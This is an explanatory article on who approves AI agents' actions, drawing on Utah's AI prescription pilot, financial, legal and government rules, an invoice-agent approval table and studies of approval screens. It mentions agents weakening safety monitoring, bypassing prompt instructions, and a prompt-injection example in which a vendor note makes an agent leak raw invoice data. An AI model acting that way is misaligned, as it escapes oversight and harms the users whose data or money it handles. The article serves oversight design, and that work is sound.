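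Utah's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice if the company's AI only renews prescriptions for medicines on an approved list. The AI may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. These terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title.

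Human review becomes lighter in three phases:

| Phase | What physicians review | When |
|---|---|---|
| One | Every renewal | Before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards |
| Three | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

In the first two phases, the physician has to judge whether the renewal is clinically appropriate, whether the AI took an accurate medication history, and how well it screened for drug interactions and assessed symptoms. These criteria are more specific than anything in the cross-sector laws on human oversight.

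Phase one originally covered the first 250 patients in total. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter rule, under which each group of medicines advances only after 250 prescriptions in that group and the office's approval. The change is sensible because 250 successful renewals of blood-pressure tablets are weak evidence that the AI can handle antidepressants. The approved list sorts its medicines into at least nine classes. If these are the groups, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every class has left phase one.

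That could take a long time, because the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests patients made between January and September 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's health-care blog *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Spread evenly over nine classes, that would be fewer than 67 each. The pilot was still in phase one in August. Its first 12 months ended in October, and any extension needed a new decision by the state, but on 1 December the blog still described the pilot as running.

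If physicians found no serious mistakes in 250 renewals, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%, or about one in 83. If they noticed only half of the serious mistakes, it could be as high as 2.4%. The assurance the threshold provides therefore depends on the share of serious mistakes physicians catch, which a count of completed reviews doesn't measure.

### What Doctronic's agreement figures mean

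In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When they didn't agree, they asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

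Doctronic has cited 97% agreement with human doctors, but that figure counts a recommendation as agreed if either of two physicians accepted it. Of every 100 recommendations, the first physician questioned nine, and the second accepted about six of those. No second physician appears to have reviewed the other 91, though one might have questioned some of them. A fairer test would have a second physician review cases from both groups without seeing the first physician's answer.

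The physicians also judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the first and second physicians could both wrongly approve the renewal. The physicians also work for Doctronic, though the state has arranged an independent evaluation.

The AI declined to recommend renewal in the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians called 31% of those escalations overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Oskowitz said the company could adjust the system to approve more renewals. Any such adjustment makes the earlier reviews less informative, because physicians were reviewing a more cautious system.

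### A physician's name on the prescription

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot. The board had learned of it only after the state signed the agreement. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because a licensed physician was still approving every renewal. That answer is reasonable for phase one but doesn't address the board's concern about the later phases, which are meant to test whether the AI can work without that approval.

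Utah's other assurance is that every refill has a licensed physician's name on it, either because that physician approved it directly or because physicians set the procedure the AI follows. In the second case, the named physician may never have seen the prescription.

The agreement also weakens the threat of discipline. The licensing division agreed not to enforce certain conduct rules against a Doctronic provider solely for being the named prescriber, if that person relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. The office's FAQ still describes the licensing standards for responsible professionals as "untouched". Patients keep their right to sue, so the physician's name on a prescription still matters in court. But it is weaker evidence that the physician would risk their licence by not reviewing the prescription.

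Accounts of phase two also differ. The agreement requires physicians to review all of the next 1,000 patients' renewals, while Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases. The state's April letter supports the stricter account, but anyone who cites the pilot as a model should confirm which version the state enforces.

Utah has approved more health AI pilots. One from Legion Health must hand a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidality, mania or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Three others approved in October could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

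### What Utah would not count as review

In November 2026 the same state office published a draft law for clinical AI that defines "meaningful review". A licensed provider would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, and have the authority to change or reject it. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) lists five practices that would not count:

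- reviewing some outputs and skipping the rest
- reviewing an output once the patient already has it
- verifying that the software worked or the paperwork is filled in, and nothing more
- treating a clinician's silence as approval
- giving a clinician so many cases, or so little time or information, that they can't judge each one

By this definition, phases two and three of the Doctronic pilot involve no meaningful review. The draft would allow such systems only under a temporary agreement with the state. The last item would also exclude a process like the one ProPublica described at Cigna, even if a licensed doctor gave the approvals.

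The draft would also require hospitals to record, for every AI tool, who may act on its output and when a clinician must review or overrule it. The draft has no bill number yet, and legislators may change it before the 2027 session ends. But the five exclusions would be useful in any industry, because an organisation can check its own process against them without first agreeing on what "meaningful" means.

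### Supervisors at US brokerages

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerages, reserves certain approvals for registered principals, who are supervisors who have normally passed a qualifying exam. A principal must approve most material for retail customers before the firm uses it. If an AI agent drafts an investment newsletter, a marketing director without the right registration can't approve it for publication, even if they have full permissions in the software.

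For other work, the rules specify the supervisor but leave much of the method to the firm. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a principal to review the firm's securities transactions, but the firm may concentrate on the riskier ones if it has a sound system for choosing them. FINRA's *GenAI* confirms that these rules apply to AI as to any other tool, and that each firm needs a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business.

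FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, posted on 27 January 2026, describes agents that devise trading strategies and carry out the trades with varying levels of human oversight. The risks FINRA identified include agents acting beyond their intended scope and authority, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). Compliance Week adds the risk of agents making decisions that no human has validated.

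None of this settles whether a principal must approve each trade an agent makes or may approve limits within which it trades. When InvestmentNews covered the post in *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*, FINRA had made no formal rule changes and was still asking firms about their experience. Its oversight report for 2026 is more definite about records. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists logs of prompts and outputs, a record of which model version the firm used and when, and regular human checks for errors or bias.

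The 2012 failure at the brokerage Knight Capital shows why a supervisor needs a specific duty to act on warnings as well as a title. On 1 August, faulty trading software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission later found that an internal system had emailed staff 97 error messages before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The firm had people who could have stopped the software, but it hadn't made anyone responsible for acting on the warning.

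### Effective challenge and named managers

In its 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and bring about changes. Under the guidance, effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. The idea is useful well beyond banking, though a bank should check its regulator's current guidance before relying on the 2011 wording.

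Effective challenge is a review of the whole model, so it can find bias that reviewers of single cases miss. But the people who test the model don't see the loan applications it later handles, so a bank may need both kinds of review.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has so far regulated AI mainly through existing rules. Under its Senior Managers Regime, a named executive answers for each important area of a firm and must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches there, but doesn't have to approve individual decisions. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the regulator to explain by the end of the year how much assurance senior managers need about the AI in their areas. Until they know, executives may ask for a person to click "approve" on everything, even if this catches little, because it looks like a reasonable step.

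### Lawyers who sign without checking

A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its facts and legal arguments. A paralegal can check every citation but can't give this certification for the lawyer.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Lawyers must check AI output, including its citations, and correct any errors before they submit it to a court. Managers must set clear policies on AI use, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that their staff follow professional rules. The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own binding rules, but courts could already punish false citations.

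The amount of checking can vary with the task. In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts doesn't necessarily have to read every contract if they have already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set and found them accurate. Utah's draft law would refuse to count similar sampling as review. Sampling is easier to defend for contract summaries than for court filings, because a lawyer can often correct a mistake in a summary before anyone relies on it, while an invented case in a filing misleads the judge as soon as the judge reads it.

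In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a federal court in Wyoming had to decide who should pay for such a mistake. A motion bearing three lawyers' signatures cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. One lawyer had drafted it with his firm's AI tool without verifying the citations. The other two, a more senior lawyer at the same firm and the local lawyer on the case, had not checked it before filing.

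The court sanctioned all three. It fined the drafter $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined the other two $1,000 each. Each signer had their own duty to inquire, so trusting a colleague was not a defence, though the smaller fines suggest that the court considered the other two less at fault. If a firm routes AI drafts through several approvers, each additional signer is another person who can be punished, but adds protection for the client only if they read the draft.

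### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets rules for when federal departments must have a person make the final decision. It covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Before using such a system, a department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which scores the system and assigns it one of four impact levels.

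| Level | Likely effect | May the system decide alone? | Who approves putting it into operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | Yes | No special approval |
| II | Moderate, short-term and likely reversible | Yes | No special approval |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | No, a person makes the final decision | The deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant |
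| IV | Very high, perpetual and irreversible | No, a person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Ministers therefore approve the system, while ordinary officials decide individual cases. This is a sensible use of their time, since a committee of ministers couldn't examine thousands of files but can consider whether the department should use such a system.

An impact score of 50% separates level II from level III. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for measures that reduce risk, the questionnaire lowers the system's impact score by 15%. A system that would have scored 55% then drops below 50%, and the department no longer has to leave the final decision to a person. This rewards good preparation, but some of the points are for procedures and documents, which may help an applicant less than an official who can change the result.

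Canada's immigration department has used a cautious version of this approach for visitor visas. Its software sorts applications and can find a straightforward applicant eligible without an officer assessing eligibility. An officer still checks for other grounds to keep the applicant out, such as a criminal record. Only an officer can refuse an application, so in principle the software cannot wrongly refuse anyone, though an officer who receives only the harder cases may come to expect problems in them.

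### High-impact AI in the US government

The US government's rules depend mainly on what the AI is used for. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, calls AI high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. It gave agencies a year to meet minimum requirements for these systems or stop using them. The requirements include testing before use, training for operators, suitable human oversight, and a way to appeal where appropriate.

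The memorandum doesn't set the rank of the person who oversees a decision. It is more exact about exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement only with a written explanation and must track the waivers. An agency could therefore know exactly who waived human oversight for a benefits system, yet have only a general description of who oversees the systems without a waiver.

### Which parts of this apply to invoices

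The sectors differ mainly in what they specify and what they leave to the organisation:

| | Health insurance (California) | Finance (US brokerages) | Court filings (US federal courts) | Government (Canada) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | A licensed professional competent in the clinical issue | A registered principal, for certain material and transactions | The lawyer who signs | An official for each case at levels III and IV; a more senior authority for the system |
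| What they must examine | The provider's recommendation, the patient's history and circumstances | Largely the firm's choice, within a reasonable supervisory system | Enough to support the facts, arguments and citations | Left largely to the department |
| What remains unclear | How long a proper review takes | Which agent actions need approval in advance | How several signers may divide the checking | How closely the official must look |

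California's rule is the hardest to satisfy by clicking "approve" without reviewing the case, because an investigator can ask whether the reviewer opened the patient's history. The finance rules are easier to adapt to new products, but a firm can technically comply by naming a supervisor who doesn't have time to do the job.

The rules in the finance column don't require a person to be licensed to pay an ordinary supplier. This would be true even if the invoice company were a brokerage, because paying for office furniture is not a securities transaction. The company's authority to pay comes from its directors and from its arrangement with the bank, which lists the people whose instructions the bank will accept. If the agent sends a payment with one of those people's credentials, the instruction will look valid to the bank even if that person didn't know about it.

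Securities rules also require a company with shares listed in the United States to maintain controls that give reasonable assurance that it spends money only as its management and directors have authorised. Management can authorise payments by category, so the rules don't require a person to approve each one. But the company must be able to show that someone with authority approved the category and that the agent stayed within it.

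The invoice company could also follow the brokerages by naming one qualified supervisor for each kind of action, such as changes to bank details, and making that supervisor responsible for acting on warnings as well as approving requests. Knight Capital's staff received warnings but were not responsible for acting on them.

Copying the health and visa rules for payments would be riskier. Those rules mostly protect people from a wrongful refusal, so they let software approve more freely than it can refuse. With payments, a wrongful approval is usually the greater danger. An invoice agent can safely hold a doubtful payment on its own for a day, but releasing one may send money to a thief.

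## Writing down who may approve what

No licence or statute specifies who may approve an ordinary supplier payment, so the invoice company has to decide and write it down. Most organisations have a document like this for spending and contracts, often called a delegation of authority. A company's authority starts with the board, which passes part of it to the chief executive, who passes smaller parts to directors and managers. Under a typical entry, a department head can sign contracts up to £25,000, the finance director can sign larger ones, and only the board can approve the largest.

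Several rules in these documents matter for agents too. Nobody can pass on more authority than they have. Authority usually belongs to a job, so people lose it when they change jobs, and they can't lend it to a colleague unless the document names a deputy. Limits apply to the whole purchase, because otherwise a manager could split a £60,000 order into three parts and sign each one. An agent might split a payment the same way with no dishonest purpose, because smaller amounts go through.

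### Permission, competence and authority

Technical permission means the software lets a person click Approve. Competence means the person can tell a good request from a bad one. Authority means the person has the right to make the decision. A person can have any of these without the others.

An administrator who maintains a company's accounts software can approve any payment in it, because repairing the software takes full access. They may also have worked in accounts for years and be good at spotting forged letters, but the company has never given them the right to spend its money. If they approve a £20,000 payment to clear a backlog, the money leaves without authorisation, even if the payment was correct.

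Software often assumes that anyone with the technical permission to approve something also has the authority to. When GitHub's Copilot agent changes code, the project's automated workflows normally wait until someone clicks a button to run them, because they may have access to passwords and other secrets. According to GitHub, anyone with write access to the project can click it. That access lets a person change the code, but their employer may never have considered whether they should also decide when to expose the project's secrets.

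### The approval table

For each kind of action, the policy has to name who may approve it, up to what limit, on what evidence and for how long. It also has to name who must not approve it, who decides above the limit, and what nobody may approve. The invoice company's policy could look like this, with invented amounts:

| Action | Who may approve | Evidence | How long approval lasts | Who must not approve | Who decides beyond the limit |
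|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to an order, within 2% of the price | Accounts manager, by standing permission | Order and delivery record | Three months | Anyone who places orders | Accounts manager, case by case |
| Pay up to £5,000 | Board, by standing permission, up to £200,000 a week in total | Matched invoice, confirmed account | Three months | Anyone who places orders | Accounts manager, case by case |
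| Pay over £5,000 and up to £50,000 | Accounts manager | Matched invoice, confirmed account | One payment, within two working days | Whoever started the run, placed the order or recently approved the supplier's new account | Finance director |
| Pay over £50,000 | Finance director and one other director | The same, plus the buyer's written confirmation | One payment, on the same day | The same people | Board, above £250,000 |
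| Change a supplier's bank details | A clerk who phones the supplier, then the accounts manager | Record of a call to a number already on file | One change, exactly as described | Whoever started the run; one person can't do both steps | Finance director, for suppliers paid over £250,000 a year |
| Change the agent's own permissions | Finance director, after which an administrator makes the change | Written reason and a list of the changes | Until a set date, at most three months away | The agent's users and the administrator | Board, for a higher payment limit |

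Nobody may approve a payment into an unconfirmed account or a payment that someone has split to stay under a limit. People also may not raise the agent's permissions by answering a prompt from the agent. They can change its permissions, but only outside the run, when no half-finished task depends on the answer.

The table adds limits to the earlier sorting of actions by risk. An automated check can compare a £60,000 invoice with its order as easily as a £600 one, but a mistake on the larger invoice costs far more, so a person now also approves it.

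The board deals with the smallest payments because a standing permission, an approval given once that covers later actions of the same kind, can release a large sum. Suppose 210 of the week's 240 payments are below £5,000 and average £900. A standing permission for them would release £189,000 a week, or nearly £2.5 million over three months. It makes sense to judge the permission by this total because granting it is a single decision, made before anyone has seen the invoices. The accounts manager could still argue that every payment is well within their £50,000 limit, since companies usually apply limits to one payment at a time.

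Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) offers a similar rule of thumb in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises that users shouldn't be able to give an agent greater permissions than they have themselves, so a clerk who isn't allowed to make payments can't gain that power by starting an agent.

### One request through the table

On Monday an email that appears to come from a packaging supplier gives new bank details and attaches an invoice for £18,400. The agent drafts the change. The clerk who started the run may not approve the change, so the software sends it to another clerk. That clerk calls the supplier on the number in the signed contract, because a thief could have put a false number in the email. The supplier confirms that it has changed banks and reads out the new account number. The clerk records the call, and the accounts manager compares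 the record with the request and approves the change.

If the agent then finds another email with a corrected account number and edits the request, the approval lapses and the clerk has to phone again. GitHub likewise dismisses an approval, whether from Copilot or a human reviewer, if someone adds changes to the pull request afterward.

The £18,400 payment is in the band the accounts manager normally approves, but the manager has just approved the new account. A dishonest manager who could approve both the account and the payment could redirect the money without anyone else's help, so the payment goes to the finance director or a named deputy. If neither answers within two working days, the request expires and the payment isn't made. AWS also recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to someone else or the system takes a safe action, usually blocking the operation.

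The product needs a way to decide which row applies to each request. AWS advises against leaving this to a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent, because a malicious email could cause the model to classify the request as low-risk. The invoice company could instead use a fixed rule that treats any edit to the account-number field as a change of bank details, even if the agent describes the edit as fixing a typo.

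### How authority leaks

Where an organisation has no policy, the agent's users often make their own. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking, according to Anthropic. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Many of these rules covered far more than their wording suggests. A rule that allows commands starting with "python" lets the agent run any program written in the Python language, including one it wrote itself to delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic considers such rules essentially the same as allowing any command. It puts the share of people with rules of this type at 43%, with another 5% allowing every command outright. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. Even if they cover only the rule-writers,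 almost half of that group had given the agent nearly unlimited permission.

Many users had also silenced prompts or switched them off, so a company can't assume that prompts appear just because the product has them. The figures don't show how many of these users were breaking an employer's rules. Some will have been working on their own projects, where they were entitled to decide.

AWS advises organisations to keep standing permissions narrow and make sure they can audit and revoke each one. Riskier actions should be ineligible for standing permission or need fresh confirmation at regular intervals. By this standard, "pay this supplier's monthly rent of £2,000 into its confirmed account until March" is a reasonable permission, but "make payments" is not.

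The agent's maker can also make the decision when a company hasn't. When auto mode became the default, it became the starting mode for companies on Anthropic's Team plan that had never chosen one. The change may well have made them safer, but they hadn't decided on it. An administrator can prevent this by setting the whole organisation's starting mode with `defaultMode` or by turning auto mode off with `disableAutoMode`. Garner Health, a US healthcare technology company, used central settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

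A default mode only determines where a session starts, and users can normally switch modes with a keystroke. Administrators who want to enforce a limit also have to disable the mode that skips prompts and make Claude Code ignore users' own permission rules. They can do both in its managed settings.

Someone also has to decide who may change such settings. In March 2026, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced that administrators of individual projects could remove the human approval described above. GitHub said that the approval slows down testing and that some teams might accept the risk of removing it. An employer might accept that risk too, but if its policy doesn't mention the setting, a project administrator can accept the risk to the whole company's secrets on the employer's behalf.

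Agents can also assume authority that nobody gave them. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. For example, if the accounts software rejects unapproved changes to a supplier's bank details, an agent can't make one just because it was asked to "tidy up the supplier list".

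### People who must not approve

Separation of duties is the rule that whoever requests or benefits from an action may not approve it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that an agent's user is expected to supervise it while usually pursuing a goal of their own. They recommend that overseers not benefit from the output they approve, and argue that this protection has the advantage of not depending on the overseer's alertness. The rule does remove a motive to approve a bad request, even when the reviewer is inattentive, but a reviewer with nothing to gain still has to read the request to notice what is wrong with it.

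GitHub doesn't let people approve changes they asked Copilot to make. Otherwise, a programmer who needed a colleague's approval for their own code could ask Copilot to write it and then approve it as somebody else's work. GitHub can enforce this rule because it records Copilot as the author and the person who made the request as co-author. The invoice agent needs its own account for the same reason. If it used a clerk's login, the software couldn't distinguish the clerk's requests from the agent's, or reliably stop that clerk from approving them.

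The rule has a drawback, because the person who made the request knows best what they wanted. A sensible approach is to ask them whether the result matches their request and leave the approval to someone else.

Two recent changes complicate GitHub's rule. In August 2026, GitHub began letting Copilot's review tool review pull requests written by Copilot's agent (GitHub, 2026). Days later, it gave administrators the option to count the tool's approval towards the required number. GitHub says that a human must still review and merge the agent's work. Even so, an administrator who turns on both features should test whether they can apply to the same pull request. If they can, GitHub's AI might both write the change and give the only approval besides the human reviewer's, and that reviewer might be the person who asked for the change.

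Administrators can also restrict Copilot's approvals to certain files. This works like a spending limit, except that it depends on which files are changed. A company might accept Copilot's approval for help pages but not for the code that sends money.

Amazon denies having the stricter rule sometimes attributed to it. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that, after several failures on its shopping site, Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) includes both this report and Amazon's statement that it has no such requirement. In its own post, Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false.

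*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an Amazon executive planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site, according to internal documents that CNBC obtained. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that a 90-day "code safety reset" required engineers working on 335 critical systems to document their changes and get two reviews. These reports and Amazon's denial could both be accurate if the reset applied to every change, whether or not AI was involved.

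A rule based on the affected system is probably better than one based on AI use. Software can detect which system a change affects, but it may not be able to detect whether an engineer used AI. Amazon says AI tools played a part in only one of the incidents, in which an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. None of the incidents involved AI-written code, so a sign-off rule for such code would have missed that one.

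### Whether a second approver helps

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it, and they have found that second checks are rarely independent. A second approver would clearly help if the two people's mistakes were independent. Two reviewers who each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, like Anthropic's testers, would then together catch about 25%.

For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, and nurses completed one for more than 93% of them. But the second nurse checked independently in only 36 cases. In the others, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, which could simply mean reading out the expected dose.

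Where the hospital required double checks, errors were not significantly less common in doses that received one than in doses that didn't. Only 231 doses lacked a complete check, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Where double checks were optional, doses that received one had fewer errors. Perhaps nurses checked more carefully when they had chosen to ask for help, but these doses may also have differed in other ways.

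Adding a second person doesn't reliably prevent automation bias. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues compared people working alone with two-person crews on simulated flight tasks. The crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the automation hadn't flagged, and as likely to follow its wrong instructions when other information contradicted them.

Bahrami and colleagues asked pairs of people to find a faint visual target and agree on an answer when they differed (*Optimally Interacting Minds*, 2010). Pairs of similar ability did better than their better member alone, as long as they could talk freely. When one partner was much weaker, the pair did worse than the stronger partner alone.

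Those pairs were looking for a faint target, which is very different from judging an invoice, and they had to agree on one answer. If either approver can refuse a request alone, a weak second reviewer can't overrule a good first reviewer's refusal. The remaining danger is that the first reviewer is less careful because somebody else will check.

For these reasons, the invoice company gives its two approvers different tasks. The clerk phones the supplier. The manager checks that the phone number was on file before the email arrived and that the account number in the call record matches the one in the request. If both only looked at the same form, the manager would mostly be confirming that the clerk had approved it.

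### Guidance from Singapore and AWS

IMDA published its framework in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). The framework is guidance on all aspects of using agents, whereas AWS's advice is mainly about how to build the approval process.

IMDA is more helpful on where an agent's authority comes from. It recommends that authority be narrow, non-transferable and limited to a set time or a single session. It also recommends that organisations record who delegated the authority and whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular person. AWS gives more detail on what happens to a request, including time limits, escalation and logs. For higher-risk actions such as payments, it suggests review by one or more people, or confirmation through a separate channel, such as the phone call to the supplier.

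IMDA and AWS both recommend human approval for actions that could do serious harm, and pay attention to unusual behaviour. IMDA mentions an agent choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, and AWS suggests considering how often requests arrive and at what time of day. The invoice company could send every bank change to the finance director once three have arrived in one day, because a thief who has learned how the process works may try several suppliers at once.

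Neither can supply the company's job titles and amounts. IMDA's first version gives "making a payment above a predefined amount" as an example of a step that needs approval, but the company has to choose the amount.

The updated framework includes a worked example from Dayos, a Singapore automation company that uses an agent for internal IT requests. About 60% of requests, including password resets, need no engineer, because the agent proposes a solution and the employee who made the request confirms it. A reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, a qualified engineer has to approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent is not allowed to carry out the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

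Dayos sorts requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review them, but this can miss conflicts of interest. Its first group includes access requests. An employee who requests access to a system and then confirms the agent's solution is approving something that benefits them. Dayos describes everything in this group as reversible, and it can withdraw access later, but if the system held salaries, the employee would still have seen them. A separate column for people who must not approve would draw attention to such conflicts.

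The policy should also name who may deploy an agent. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's examples, sorts agents into five levels by factors such as what they may do and how closely people oversee them. Agents at the lowest levels go through a light process, while those at higher levels need an impact assessment or a technical review. By default, MSD also confines agents that come with outside software to that software, so a supplier can't widen an agent's reach by adding a feature.

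### Would detailed limits bring back the prompts?

A policy with this many limits could seem certain to produce the flood of prompts that made reviewers careless. But most limits decide which actions can go ahead without a prompt. In an ordinary week, the invoice company's table might require these decisions:

| Request | Number a week | Decisions by people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Invoices outside the matching tolerance | 12 | 12 |
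| Payments over £5,000 and up to £50,000 | 27 | 27 |
| Payments over £50,000, with two approvers | 3 | 6 |
| Bank changes, with a caller and an approver | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **44** | **49** |

That is about ten decisions a day, shared among several people, while the agent takes roughly 2,300 actions a week. The numbers are invented and depend heavily on the thresholds. If half of the 210 small payments are above £500, lowering the first limit from £5,000 to £500 would add 105 decisions a week and roughly triple the total. The extra work could make reviewers less careful, even if the company lowered the limit as a precaution.

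Some companies already work in a similar way. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, built a prototype that approved the routine 90% of actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a person. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), written for Anthropic, describes this and other customers' arrangements. A manager at Garner Health stops auto mode from approving messages to other people, and an engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. Anthropic sells the product and chose these success stories, which include no catch rates, but they show that long uninterrupted runs are possible with a few limits on consequences.

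The objection applies more strongly to limits on individual commands. Garner's manager described maintaining lists of approved commands as tedious, and some harmless combinations of commands were still rejected. The invoice table avoids much of this work because it limits amounts, accounts and permissions, which change less often than the commands an agent uses.

Overly tight limits also encourage people to evade them. According to Anthropic, constant prompts were pushing Gusto's engineers towards turning off permission checks entirely. AWS recommends reviewing approval records for signs of fatigue and adjusting the thresholds. If the accounts manager hasn't refused a payment in six months, the company might raise the £5,000 limit, but it should first find out whether the manager has been reading the requests.

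## What the approval screen should show

Tight limits can cut a reviewer's queue to a few requests a day, but the reviewer may still approve a bad one if the screen doesn't show what is wrong with it. In the 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues surveyed, most approval prompts showed only a raw command on one line, and a few gave no context at all. The most informative displays, such as a marked-up comparison of an edited file, came with rarer kinds of approval.

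Even an exact description of the next step can miss a fault in the steps that led to it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives an example close to the invoice company's work. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent follows instructions planted in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can tell that sending it would break the user's instruction.

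The paper's term for this is a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a payment to a banned recipient, is visible in the request itself, so highlighting the recipient may be enough to expose it. In the cumulative case, highlighting the auditor's name would only reassure the reviewer.

### Four screens and 960 decisions

The researchers tested four screens on 80 volunteers, with 20 people using each. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The third and fourth screens contained the same facts, arranged differently.

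| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

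Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the first screen and the third, and by another 8.3 points when the researchers rearranged those facts. The effect of rearranging is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the estimated reduction was 7.9 points, but the true effect could plausibly range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. People also decided about five seconds faster with the rearranged screen than with the log, which is better evidence in its favor.

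Compared with the plain prompt, the best screen doubled the time per decision and raised false rejections from about 8% to 14%. In the invoice company's example, the screen would add about 14 minutes a week for 49 decisions. It would add nearly 11 hours if people had to approve all 2,300 of the agent's weekly actions, so a screen this detailed is practical only if the company has already cut the number of requests.

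The volunteers still approved about one in four unsafe requests. They were unpaid and had nothing at stake, so professionals might do better. But half the requests in their sessions of about 20 minutes were unsafe, whereas a real reviewer may see hundreds of harmless requests first and, as the studies of approval fatigue suggest, stop reading.

The rearranged screen showed no advantage when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with either the log or the rearranged screen. These numbers are small, but the paper's explanation is plausible. One sentence may be too short to convey a chain that runs through several files, and a diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better.

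### Four design principles

The best screen in the study followed four principles.

First, the screen should quote the user's original instruction, because people's memory of what they asked for drifts while an agent works. This matters more at the invoice company, where the accounts manager who approves a change usually didn't start the run and may never have seen the instruction.

The screen should also show the exact action the software will take if the reviewer approves, including the tool, the file or record, and the recipient.

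The screen should next show the combined effect of the action and the steps that led to it, in one statement directly above the buttons. In the auditor example, the statement begins, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and adds that the proposed action would send that file to the auditor. The statement doesn't include a verdict on whether this is a violation. The reviewer decides that by comparing the statement with "summary totals only".

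Finally, each claim should link to its evidence. The reviewer can open the two log entries that show where the rows came from. If some evidence is missing, the screen should show that, because a confident summary that hides the gap could cause the automation bias the screen is meant to reduce. The study didn't test this risk, because all the statements volunteers saw were accurate. The researchers say a future study should include wrong ones.

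### Facts from an independent record

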